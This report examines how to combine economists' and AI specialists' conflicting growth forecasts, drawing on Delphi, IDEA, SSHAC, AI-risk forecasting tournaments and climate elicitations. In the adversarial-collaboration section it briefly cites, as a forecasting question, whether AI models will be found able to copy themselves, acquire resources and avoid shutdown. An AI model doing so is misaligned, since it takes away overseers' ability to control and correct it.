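Reciprocal scoring is meant to reward good forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Ezra Karger, the lead author of the growth survey, and several co-authors proposed it in 2021. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into groups that cannot communicate. Each person predicts another group's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. If that group is well informed and trying to be accurate, and she can't guess how it will err, her best prediction of its median is her own best estimate of the truth. In a test on questions whose answers could be checked, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for accuracy.

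The argument fails when a forecaster knows, or thinks she knows, how the other group will err. An AI specialist who expects 10% growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress knows that economists expect about 3.5%. If she is paid for predicting the economists' median, she should answer 3.5% whatever she believes. Her score then shows how well she understands economists, but not whether she or they are right about growth.

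Reciprocal scoring also penalises a person who is right when everyone else is wrong. In 2022, domain experts gave an 8.6% chance to the Olympiad result that AI achieved in 2025. If Grace had privately thought it 40% likely, and the organisers had penalised her by the squared gap between her answer and the experts', she would have scored worse by reporting 40% than by reporting 8.6%.

| Grace's answer | Penalty measured against the experts | Penalty measured against the outcome |
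|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.099 | 0.36 |

She would have done far better by hiding her view. In a linear pool, most of the probability of extreme growth comes from the minority who think it plausible, so a rule like this could remove the forecasts the analyst most needs to see.

Forecasts of other people's answers are also easy to misread. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, and Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of a rapid-progress world. But an expert could also answer 23% while being sure that progress will be moderate, if they expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error.

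Reciprocal scoring suits growth forecasts better within a profession than between professions. Two separate panels of economists could each predict the other's median, which would reward careful work on a question that won't resolve for decades. But an error shared by the whole profession wouldn't lower either panel's score, because both panels would make it.

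## Does Delphi or other structured discussion close the gap?

Nobody can score forecasts for the late 2040s yet, so we can't use the groups' track records to decide how much weight each one deserves. Discussion doesn't require waiting for outcomes, and if economists and AI specialists know different things, sharing what they know should bring their forecasts closer together for good reasons. Structured discussion has a fairly good record on questions with checkable answers, but it changed very little in the two most direct tests on forecasters who disagreed about AI.

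### How Delphi works

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed Delphi at RAND. Their 1963 paper, *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*, describes a trial they had run about ten years earlier. Seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The experts answered five questionnaires without debating one another, and between rounds Dalkey and Helmer passed on facts and considerations that panel members had raised. The first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and the last from roughly 170 to 360. The trial showed that Delphi can narrow disagreement among experts, but it could not show whether their estimates became more accurate, because nobody could check the answer.

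In the first round of a modern Delphi on growth, the organiser might send every panelist the same question and ask each to reply privately with 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts and reasons. She then sends everyone the panel's median, the range of the middle half of the forecasts and the reasons, all without names. In round two, panelists revise their forecasts, and anyone still outside that range explains why. The organiser circulates those explanations and asks for another revision. She stops when the answers settle, usually after two to four rounds, and reports the final median.

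Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a Nobel laureate, and for the laureate to change his mind without embarrassment. Sending all feedback through the organiser keeps the most talkative member from dominating. But if the feedback tells a panelist only that the median is 3.5%, the panelist may move towards it just to fit in.

### Delphi against averages and meetings

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments on the method. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of separate individuals' answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, also with two ties. If the methods were equally good, Delphi would win at least 12 of 14 untied comparisons less than 1% of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats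 discussion groups is much weaker, since chance alone would produce at least five wins in six about one time in nine. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. They also warned that many of the experiments used students and almanac questions, with much cruder feedback than a real Delphi would provide.

A later experiment found smaller differences. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2011), 227 people estimated the answers to ten factual questions, all percentages. The four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy overall. Delphi matched face-to-face meetings on eight questions and beat them on two. It was also more accurate than averaging the answers people gave beforehand.

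One explanation for Delphi's advantage is that the least informed members change their answers most, which moves the median towards the better-informed members. That is plausible for almanac questions, where someone who knows the answer has a reason to stick to it. On a panel about transformative AI, the members who change their answers least may just be the most attached to their theories of growth.

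### Discussion with a private second forecast

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts discuss their forecasts but don't have to agree. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) explain it in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*. Each expert first researches the question alone. For a quantity, she gives her lowest plausible value, her highest, her best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies in that range. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers under code names and leads a discussion of why they differ. Each expert then makes a second forecast in private, and the analyst combines these second forecasts with a formula.

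Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) divided 76 people into eight groups to forecast 14 quantities and events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The pooled forecasts almost always beat individual ones, and discussion improved both, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. Clearer wording would also help with the 2026 growth survey, whose respondents read the scenarios in different ways.

The Sheffield method, which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, aims for a single distribution. The experts study a shared file of evidence, write down their own judgments privately, and then compare and debate them. A facilitator then asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after reading the evidence and hearing the whole debate. The group agrees on a distribution to represent that observer's beliefs, and the facilitator reads out what it implies (for example, a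 5% chance of growth above 10%) so that members can object.

An economist who expects 3.5% growth can accept that such an observer would take the case for 10% seriously, so experts can agree on the observer's distribution while disagreeing about growth. Panels that assess earthquake risk at nuclear sites rely on a similar idea. But somebody still has to decide how far the specialists' arguments would persuade the observer. The method therefore leaves the weighting to the meeting, where a forceful member or facilitator can influence the answer.

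### Four months of paid argument

The XPT had superforecasters and domain experts debate for longer than most Delphi panels do. According to its recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, teams would write explanations meant to persuade others. Hadshar, in an overview written with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a four-stage process that rewarded both accuracy and persuasion. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers later merged these into mixed teams. In the last stage, each mixed team read another mixed team's arguments and made its final forecasts.

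After the discussions, the median AI expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Both groups made similar forecasts of near-term AI progress, so sharing news about current systems was unlikely to close the gap.

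Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that participants' forecasts would have converged if they had weighed evidence like ideal statisticians. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, more so on questions about the distant future, where they would not soon be embarrassed by being wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term, and overestimated other people's long-term forecasts of AI risk.

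Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one said that written threads were a poor way to resolve such complex disagreements and that he had wanted calls. Another recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, then usually waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. They also felt no connection to a team of "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Anonymity protects people from social pressure, but it can also remove their motivation to engage. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs.

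### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The institute designed its next study partly to answer such complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. It ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about AI. They discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

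Moderators ran about 35 one-hour video calls, each between a sceptic of AI risk and a participant concerned about it. Each person had to summarise the other's view and then help look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The sceptics also read a set of essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

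| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest forecast | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest forecast | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

The gap between the medians shrank only from 24.9 points to 19.9, and the most worried sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the other camp. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, partly because of outside events. Three of the six cited the growing attention of governments and the public to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4, which they could have learned about without the discussion. Only one cited a better understanding of a relevant historical rate, how often other species died out after humans arose.

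Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. In a final survey, each camp's list of the other side's best arguments largely matched the other side's own list. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and 22 people are too few to rule out that different debaters would have done better. But the participants were more engaged, and got more help, than members of an ordinary forecasting panel.

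### How much could new evidence help?

Participants and staff proposed about 250 questions, and the team tested the best of them. For each one, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen by 2030 and the probability of catastrophe if it did. From these estimates, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the answer to each question should narrow the gap between every pair of opponents.

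The best question was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The table shows how a typical pair, given the aliases Blake and Yael, would respond.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, before knowing | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
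| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two people's odds that evaluators would reach this conclusion, which gives a probability of 22%. Weighting the last two gaps by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, 1 point less than before. They report a reduction of 5.35%, or 1.2 points, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. By either measure, the best question the two camps found in eight weeks would remove about a twentieth of their disagreement.

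The reduction depends on whose odds the analyst uses. At Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, and at Blake's 15% it is 20.9. This is because a consistent forecaster can't expect her own forecast to rise or fall on average, or she would already have changed it. If two consistent forecasters give an event the same probability, and the higher forecaster will stay higher whatever happens, the expected gap between them can't shrink. Useful questions are therefore ones where the camps give different probabilities but agree about what each outcome would mean.

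Low probabilities also limit how far forecasters can expect their estimates to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think she has more than a 10% chance of later raising her estimate above 1%. People who are nearly certain expect to learn almost nothing, whichever question is chosen.

### What kept the camps apart

The two camps disagreed more about how soon AI will be dangerous than about where it is heading. Both thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave similar odds to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs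 over the whole period. The median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

The underlying disagreement was about where to start. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Their opponents started from what happened to other species when humans spread, and replied that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Economists and AI specialists have a similar dispute when one side starts from two centuries of modest growth and the other from the effects of automating research.

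Each camp also trusted its own people. The 2030 question that mattered most to sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried about AI. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, would halve their own risk estimates. If they did, the median concerned forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's forecast would not change. Learning the answer would be expected to widen the gap by about 10%, again on the logarithmic scale.

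### Agreement through evidence and agreement through conformity

Following one's peers can be reasonable. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks participants mostly assumed that if people they trusted had changed their minds by 2030, surprising new information must have come to light. Psychologists call this informational influence. The other possibility is normative influence, in which people go along with their group because they want to belong.

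In theory, informational influence can produce complete agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with the same starting beliefs can't disagree once their conclusions and their rationality are common knowledge among them. The paper notes that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice. The two camps in the adversarial collaboration plainly started with different beliefs, so their continued disagreement is not necessarily irrational.

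An analyst who sees only the final forecasts can mistake conformity for learning. In the 2026 growth survey, the median AI specialist expected growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s under rapid AI progress, and the middle half of specialists ranged from 3.1% to 10.0%. Suppose that in each of three further rounds they moved their forecasts 30% of the way to the median, without hearing any arguments. The median would stay at 5.3%, but the middle half would then range only from 4.5% to 6.9%. Forecasts of double-digit growth would nearly disappear, although nobody had learned anything about how likely it was.

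In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students the same factual questions several times. When students could see one another's estimates, their estimates converged and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate.

Organisers can also create a consensus by mistake or on purpose. In a Delphi study of teacher education around 1970, Cyphert and Gant gave panelists a falsely high group rating for an item the panelists had rated below average, and the panelists then rated it well above average. A growth panel could run a similar test without deception by showing a random half of the panelists only the economists' median and the other half only the AI specialists' median. If each half moved towards the figure it saw, the difference between the halves would measure the influence of the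 numbers alone. The organiser could then reveal both medians and circulate the reasons to see how much further the arguments moved people.

It would also help to have a control group of panelists who forecast at the start and the end without joining the discussion. The adversarial collaboration had no such group, so it can't show how far the concerned group's forecasts would have fallen in those two months without debate. The organiser could also score both rounds on seed questions that resolve within months, since learning should improve those scores, while conformity should mostly narrow people's intervals.

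Asking people why they revised is easier but less reliable. Participants in the collaboration often predicted that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but several later lowered them because of policy. Their conditional forecasts were also unstable. When they had ten minutes to consider a scenario in which AI killed people in two escalating incidents, the median concerned participant put the later risk of catastrophe at 37%. With about an hour, the median fell to 17%. Researchers in other fields have also had trouble describing their own changes of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

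### What this means for a growth panel

Both experiments were about catastrophe, and growth may be easier to discuss. The institute picked the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, whereas the forecasts of economists and AI specialists overlap a good deal. Forecasters also get new growth statistics every quarter but no regular feedback on the risk of extinction.

The collaboration included growth as a side question, and the two groups disagreed just as sharply. The concerned group's median probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. The lowest forecast in the concerned group was 15%, and the highest among the sceptics was 11.2%. The medians were 25% and 10% for a less extreme outcome, US growth averaging at least 4% from 2023 to 2030. The median participant in each group said that learning whether this happened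 would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Some thought 4% was within the normal range, and many saw no clear link between growth and risk. Nobody asked participants how learning this would change their forecasts of later growth, which a growth panel would need to know.

A growth panel could use the same method with a question closer to the disagreement, such as whether productivity will jump by 2030 in the industries that adopt AI first. Suppose Hannah, an economist, expects 3.5% growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress, and Ivan, an AI specialist, expects 5.3%. Hannah gives the jump a 20% chance and would forecast 5% growth if it happened and 3.1% if it didn't. Ivan gives it a 50% chance and would forecast 6.6% if it happened and 4% if it didn't. Their gap of 1.8 points would fall to 1.6 if the jump happened and 0.9 if it didn't. Discussion alone might not change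 either forecast, but it could help them find this question and commit to their answers in advance.

IDEA suits such a panel better than a method that requires consensus. Economists and AI specialists could compare evidence and agree on what the scenarios mean, then forecast again privately. The analyst should keep both rounds and publish the spread of each, with the reasons people gave for changing their forecasts. If the second-round forecasts are closer together but score no better on the seed questions, the first-round spread is the safer guide to the panel's uncertainty.

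## How have other fields handled a split between disciplines?

Researchers in other fields have had to combine expert judgments that conflicted at least as sharply, on climate damage, earthquake hazard, economic growth over centuries and melting ice sheets. In most of these cases, the result depended more on how the researchers treated a few experts with extreme views than on how they weighted everyone else.

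### Economists and natural scientists on climate damage

In the early 1990s, the economist William Nordhaus interviewed 19 experts about the cost of global warming. Ten were economists, four were other social scientists, and five were natural scientists or engineers. *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus 1994) reports that their best guesses of the loss from 3°C of warming by 2090 ranged from 0% to 21% of world output, with a median of 1.9% and a mean of 3.6%. Natural scientists expected losses 20 to 30 times as large as mainstream economists did. By comparison, AI specialists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress is only about 1.5 times the economists'.

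Nordhaus also asked for the probability that 3°C of warming would cut world output by a quarter or more. The mean answer was 4.8% and the median 0.5%, so the choice between them changed the estimated risk about tenfold.

Nordhaus reported such averages without trying to reconcile the disciplines. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, then tested how much the pessimists would change policy by putting the experts' answers, including the outlying ones, into DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. The standard model's recommended carbon tax for 1995 was about $5 a ton. With the experts' answers in place of the model's damage estimates, the median recommended tax was about $23 and the mean about $40. Roughgarden and Schneider also modelled damage to markets separately from damage to things without a price, such as ecosystems. The disciplines probably disagreed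 partly because they counted different amounts of non-market damage. The 2026 growth survey has a milder version of this problem, since some of its most optimistic respondents doubted that GDP would still measure what matters.

Economists expected more damage in later surveys. Howard and Sylvan (2016) surveyed everyone who had published on climate change in a leading economics or environmental economics journal since 1994. The respondents' average estimate of the loss from 3°C of warming by 2090 was about 10% of output, nearly three times the mean in Nordhaus's survey. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) invited 2,169 economists with doctorates, and 738 (34%) answered. They expected climate damage to reach about 5% of world output by 2075 if warming continued on its current path.

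These surveys sampled different people from Nordhaus's, and economists who choose to study climate change may worry about it more than other economists do. They also left out natural scientists, so they can't show whether the gap between the disciplines has closed. But if economists did move towards the natural scientists, then the natural scientists' warning was the better one, and a median taken in 1994 would have hidden it.

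### One expert and the risk of earthquakes

In the 1980s, two groups estimated how often strong earthquakes would shake nuclear power plants in the central and eastern United States. One was Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the other was the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund. Strong earthquakes are rare there, so both groups relied heavily on expert judgment.

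In a seismic hazard analysis, some experts estimate where earthquakes will occur, how often, and how large they will be. Others estimate how strongly the ground will shake at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. The analyst combines their estimates to get the yearly probability that shaking at a plant will exceed some level, then averages over the experts' different models.

Livermore had five experts on ground motion, and one of them favoured a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others did. Averaging made this model dominate the result. If four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 1 in 4,800. That is 21 times the other four experts' estimate, and the fifth expert accounts for 96% of it. The median is still 1 in 100,000. Livermore's mean hazard was much higher than the industry's,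 which left the regulator with two apparently authoritative estimates of the same hazard. The laboratory later interviewed its experts again and lowered its estimates.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the industry's institute then sponsored a committee to recommend how to run such studies. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded that differences between studies usually came from how analysts had run them, not from the science. Their recommendations became known as the SSHAC guidelines, after the committee's initials.

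The committee distinguished four meanings of "consensus": experts all believe in the same model, they all hold the same probability distribution, they hold different distributions but agree that a certain combined one represents the panel, or they agree that a combined distribution represents the wider scientific community. The first two are rarely possible on a hard question, and the guidelines aim for the fourth.

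In the most elaborate version, the organisers give every panelist the same data, and scientists defend their preferred models at workshops where the panelists question them. Each panelist then has to stop arguing for a favourite model and act as an evaluator, judging how much support every model deserves. She gives a distribution that covers the views of the informed community, including those she does not share. A technical facilitator with expertise in the subject challenges the answers, feeds them back to the panel and assembles the result.

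The facilitator aims for a process in which equal weights are fair because everyone has seen the same evidence and considered every model. The facilitator may give less weight to a panelist who refuses to consider the alternatives, which differs from removing an outlier because the number is inconvenient. A panelist with an extreme model can keep it in the final distribution by persuading the evaluators that it deserves, say, 10% of the weight. On a panel of five, the model no longer gets a fifth of the weight automatically.

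The committee defined four levels of study, increasing in cost and complexity from 1 to 4. The National Academies reviewed the guidelines and judged that the full procedure would almost certainly be used only for major critical facilities. USGS's *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (2009) reviewed the experience from studies at the top two levels. In later guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the four levels but asked for the range of technically defensible interpretations, so panelists don't have to guess what a hypothetical community would think.

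The same method could settle part of the dispute over AI. Under the guidelines, an economist who forecast 3.5% growth in the late 2040s would also have to say how much weight models of automated research deserve, and an AI specialist would have to do the same for bottlenecks. The weakness is that the facilitator has to decide who belongs to the informed community. Seismologists who disagree about a model still share a physical theory, a set of recordings and professional training. In contrast, few economists can evaluate a claim about what AI systems will soon do, and few engineers can evaluate a growth model.

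### Surveys of growth to 2100

The closest precedents are two projects that asked economists to forecast growth over one to three centuries, because the damage from climate change depends on how rich future people will be. Both forecast growth in output per person, averaged over the whole period.

In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) estimated that world output per person will grow by a median of 2.1% a year to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, which used the results, the team began sending its questionnaire in the summer of 2014 to 25 notable growth economists, some suggested by others on the list. It asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of growth for 2010–2050 and 2010–2100. It included no seed questions,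 so the team had no accuracy scores with which to weight the economists.

The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) combined interim results from 11 experts in two ways and got almost the same answer. The experts' mean growth forecasts for the century ranged from 0.6% to 4.3%, and their standard deviations from 0.17 to 2.16 percentage points. The first method averaged each percentile across the experts and fitted a normal curve to the averages, which gave a mean of 2.29% and a standard deviation of 1.15 points. The second averaged the experts' means and standard deviations.

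A linear pool of the same 11 fitted curves, which also reflects the spread of the experts' means, has a much fatter upper tail.

| Method, for world growth per person to 2100 | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of growth above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging percentiles | 2.3% | 1.15 points | 0.9% |
| Linear pool of the 11 experts | 2.3% | 1.57 points | 4.7% |

The expert who forecast 4.3% accounts for just over half of the linear pool's figure. Similarly, a minority of respondents supplied most of the probability of very fast growth in the 2026 growth survey.

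### Cooke's weights applied to growth until 2300

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, ran the other project to improve estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The gas stays in the air so long that the calculation needs growth forecasts up to 2300. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021), which Cooke co-wrote, describes how the team obtained these forecasts with the classical model.

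The team interviewed ten economists in 2019 and 2020, for about two hours each, after asking their peers for nominations. The panel included Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Robert Gordon, Chad Jones and Melissa Dell. Gordon has long argued that the great inventions are behind us, and Brynjolfsson has argued that digital technology will raise growth. The panel therefore included both sides of economists' main dispute about technology, but no one from an AI company.

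After four practice questions, the experts answered 11 seed questions without looking anything up. Three asked for average growth from 1980 to 2017 in China, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and three asked how much growth had varied from year to year in the same places. One asked for the average error of the Congressional Budget Office's five-year growth forecasts. The last four asked what it costs to start a business, and how long it takes to enforce a contract, in poor and rich countries. These questions test whether an economist knows the limits of her knowledge of the recent past, but not whether she can recognise a change in the trend of the richest economies, which a forecast to 2300 mostly depends on.

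One of the ten experts declined the test. Six of the other nine met the usual 5% threshold for calibration, compared with about a quarter of the experts in Cooke's 49 newer panels. The cut-off that maximised the pool's score would have given one expert all the weight. Rennert and colleagues rejected that result because removing this expert would have changed the forecast about as much as the experts differed from one another. They instead gave all six who passed weights ranging from 3% to 30%.

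The project used the same model for a panel of ten specialists on future emissions, and every expert kept some weight. The table shows both panels' scores on their seed questions.

| Panel and weights | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, equal weights | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Growth, performance weights | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Emissions, equal weights | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
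| Emissions, performance weights | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Performance weights more than doubled the growth panel's score and raised the emissions panel's by about a quarter. Nearly all the gain comes from narrower intervals, since the difference in calibration between 0.37 and 0.49 means little with 11 questions. The scores are also in-sample, so they overstate the benefit of performance weights.

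The evidence that the economists really differed in calibration is weak. When the team shuffled the answers among the experts 1,000 times, the real panel's average calibration score exceeded that of only 14% of the shuffled panels, and its best score exceeded the best score of only 36%. The experts did differ consistently in information, meaning how narrow their intervals were. Rennert and colleagues' conclusion that chance does not explain the differences in performance therefore holds for information, but the differences in calibration, which has most of the influence on the weights, could easily be luck.

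Each economist gave five percentiles (the 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th) of output per person in the rich countries of the OECD in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The team fitted a curve to each economist's percentiles and combined the curves in two linear pools, one with equal weights and one with performance weights. Most of the economists expected slower growth than over the past century. The equal-weight pool had the higher median at every date, but the two medians had almost converged by 2300, so the choice of weights mattered little for the central forecast.

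The appendix's finding of "no evidence of diverging schools of thought" on the panel refers to the answers to the seed questions, where economists who know the same data should agree. The experts' uncertainty about long-run growth did vary considerably, and the widest ranges came partly from people who allowed for events with no historical precedent.

The experts also struggled to exclude the effects of climate change from their growth forecasts. The team wanted them excluded because its own model would add them later. Two of the ten gave adjusted figures, and several others said that climate change was a main reason for their low forecasts but that they could not separate it from everything else. An economist who has to forecast growth "without transformative AI" may find it just as hard to exclude AI's effects.

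### What the growth project did with extreme growth

The experts thought it very unlikely that growth would stay above 4% for long. The pool's 99th percentile for average growth from 2020 to 2300 was 4.4% a year. At that rate, people in 2300 would be about 170,000 times as rich as today, even though 4.4% sounds modest next to AI specialists' forecasts.

Averages over centuries also hide short bursts of growth. If income per person grew by 20% a year for 20 years and by 1.5% for the next 260, the average would be only 2.7%, well inside the panel's range. So the panel's caution about three centuries is compatible with explosive growth in the 2040s, and the 4.4% figure is not evidence against it.

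Rennert and colleagues combined the economists' answers with a statistical model by Müller, Stock and Watson, which used 118 years of data from 113 countries to simulate 2,000 possible paths of growth. They then adjusted the probabilities of these paths to match a blend of the model's and the economists' distributions. The economists' share of the blend rose steadily from zero in 2030 to about 12% in 2050, 41% in 2100 and 100% in 2200, following advice to rely more on judgment at longer horizons.

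This schedule looks backwards for AI. The reason to consult experts is that AI might break the historical trend within the next few decades, which is when the blend relies most on that trend. The method also only changes the probabilities of existing paths, so if none of the 2,000 simulations contains a takeoff driven by automated research, even a very confident expert cannot add one.

The team also limited extreme values directly. For each horizon up to 150 years, it found the fastest and slowest sustained growth any country had recorded. Over 50 years, the record is 7.0% a year, set by Equatorial Guinea between 1958 and 2008. The team compared these records with the extremes of the experts' pooled forecasts, used whichever limit was looser, and moved simulated values beyond it back to the limit. This affected less than 1% of the values in each tail. But the 50-year record allows incomes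 to rise only 29-fold, and an economy growing at 30% a year would pass that in 13 years. The project therefore excluded explosive growth of any length by assumption. That is reasonable for a climate study, but in a study of AI it would settle in advance whether explosive growth is possible.

Rennert and colleagues left out one economist's forecasts because they included events that would end civilisation, which were outside the survey's scope and pulled the pool towards extreme values. A linear pool includes every member's extreme views, so the team had to either accept their effect or remove the economist. Following the earthquake guidelines would have been better, because the team would have asked all ten economists how much probability the collapse of civilisation deserves.

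The effect of the extreme futures depended on how the discount rate was set. With a fixed rate of 2% a year, dropping the richest and poorest 1% of futures cut the average social cost of carbon from $1,557 a ton to $450. When the rate rose and fell with growth, as most economists would recommend, dropping them changed the average by less than 1.5%, because a dollar of damage counts for less in a very rich world. An analyst who combines forecasts of AI-driven growth should likewise check whether the extreme forecasts change the result before spending months on them. They may hardly affect a pension projection but may determine the answer to a question about chip supply or social insurance.

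For population, the project asked nine demographers to review a statistical forecast instead of giving distributions of their own. They agreed that its range for world fertility in 2300 was too narrow, and suggested lowering the bottom of the range from 1.66 children per woman to 1.2. The modellers widened the range by adding a source of worldwide variation to the model. Because the demographers all reviewed one model and kept its structure, this method needed no weights. Economists and AI specialists could review a growth model in the same way.

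The team's 2022 estimate of the social cost of carbon, $185 a ton, relied on these forecasts, as did the Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of $190.

### Ice sheets and a long upper tail

Ice-sheet specialists disagree about how quickly the ice in Greenland and Antarctica could break up, and their models leave out or simplify some important processes. In 2018 a team led by the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber, again including Cooke, asked a panel about this and combined the answers using performance weights.

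| Warming by 2100 | Sea-level rise from ice sheets, median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Performance weights usually narrow a pool, but this one still had a 95th percentile more than three times its median under 5°C of warming. Adding the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of glaciers brings total sea-level rise at the 95th percentile above 2 metres, more than twice the upper figure in the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). So weighting experts by their scores on seed questions does not always remove experts who consider extreme outcomes plausible.

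It can still make the tail depend on very few experts, since this panel's weights varied widely with the choice of seed questions.

The IPCC's 2021 report kept the high-end estimates of sea-level rise out of its main projections, which gave a likely range based on processes that scientists understand fairly well. It published separate projections, labelled as low confidence, that drew on the expert panel. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. Coastal planners can use the likely range for a car park and the low-confidence projections for a nuclear plant.

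### Where AI-driven growth is harder

Glaciologists measure the ice sheets every year and seismologists record thousands of small earthquakes, so both fields have partial evidence about the process in dispute. No such record exists yet for growth under transformative AI. Climate and earthquake experts also had years to refine their procedures while what they studied stayed much the same, whereas AI would have changed by the time a level 4 study finished. An elicitation about AI would need to be cheap enough to repeat, which favours surveys like LEAP over a single large panel. Alternatively, a panel could agree in advance how new evidence will change its forecasts.

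The earthquake studies usefully divided the work between one group of experts on where and how often earthquakes happen and another on how the ground shakes, so nobody had to be an expert on both. A growth panel could divide its question in the same way between AI specialists and economists. But Livermore's trouble came from a single expert within the ground-motion group, and most of the disagreement in the 2026 growth survey is also about the second step, the effect of AI on the economy. Dividing the question would help a facilitator see where to spend her time, but she would still need people from both disciplines for that step.

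## Should the groups be merged into one forecast at all?

An analyst with forecasts from economists and AI specialists can merge them into one distribution, ask each group only about the part of the question it knows, or publish the forecasts side by side and let readers weight them. This choice can change the answer more than the pooling formula does, and the right option depends on what the forecast is for.

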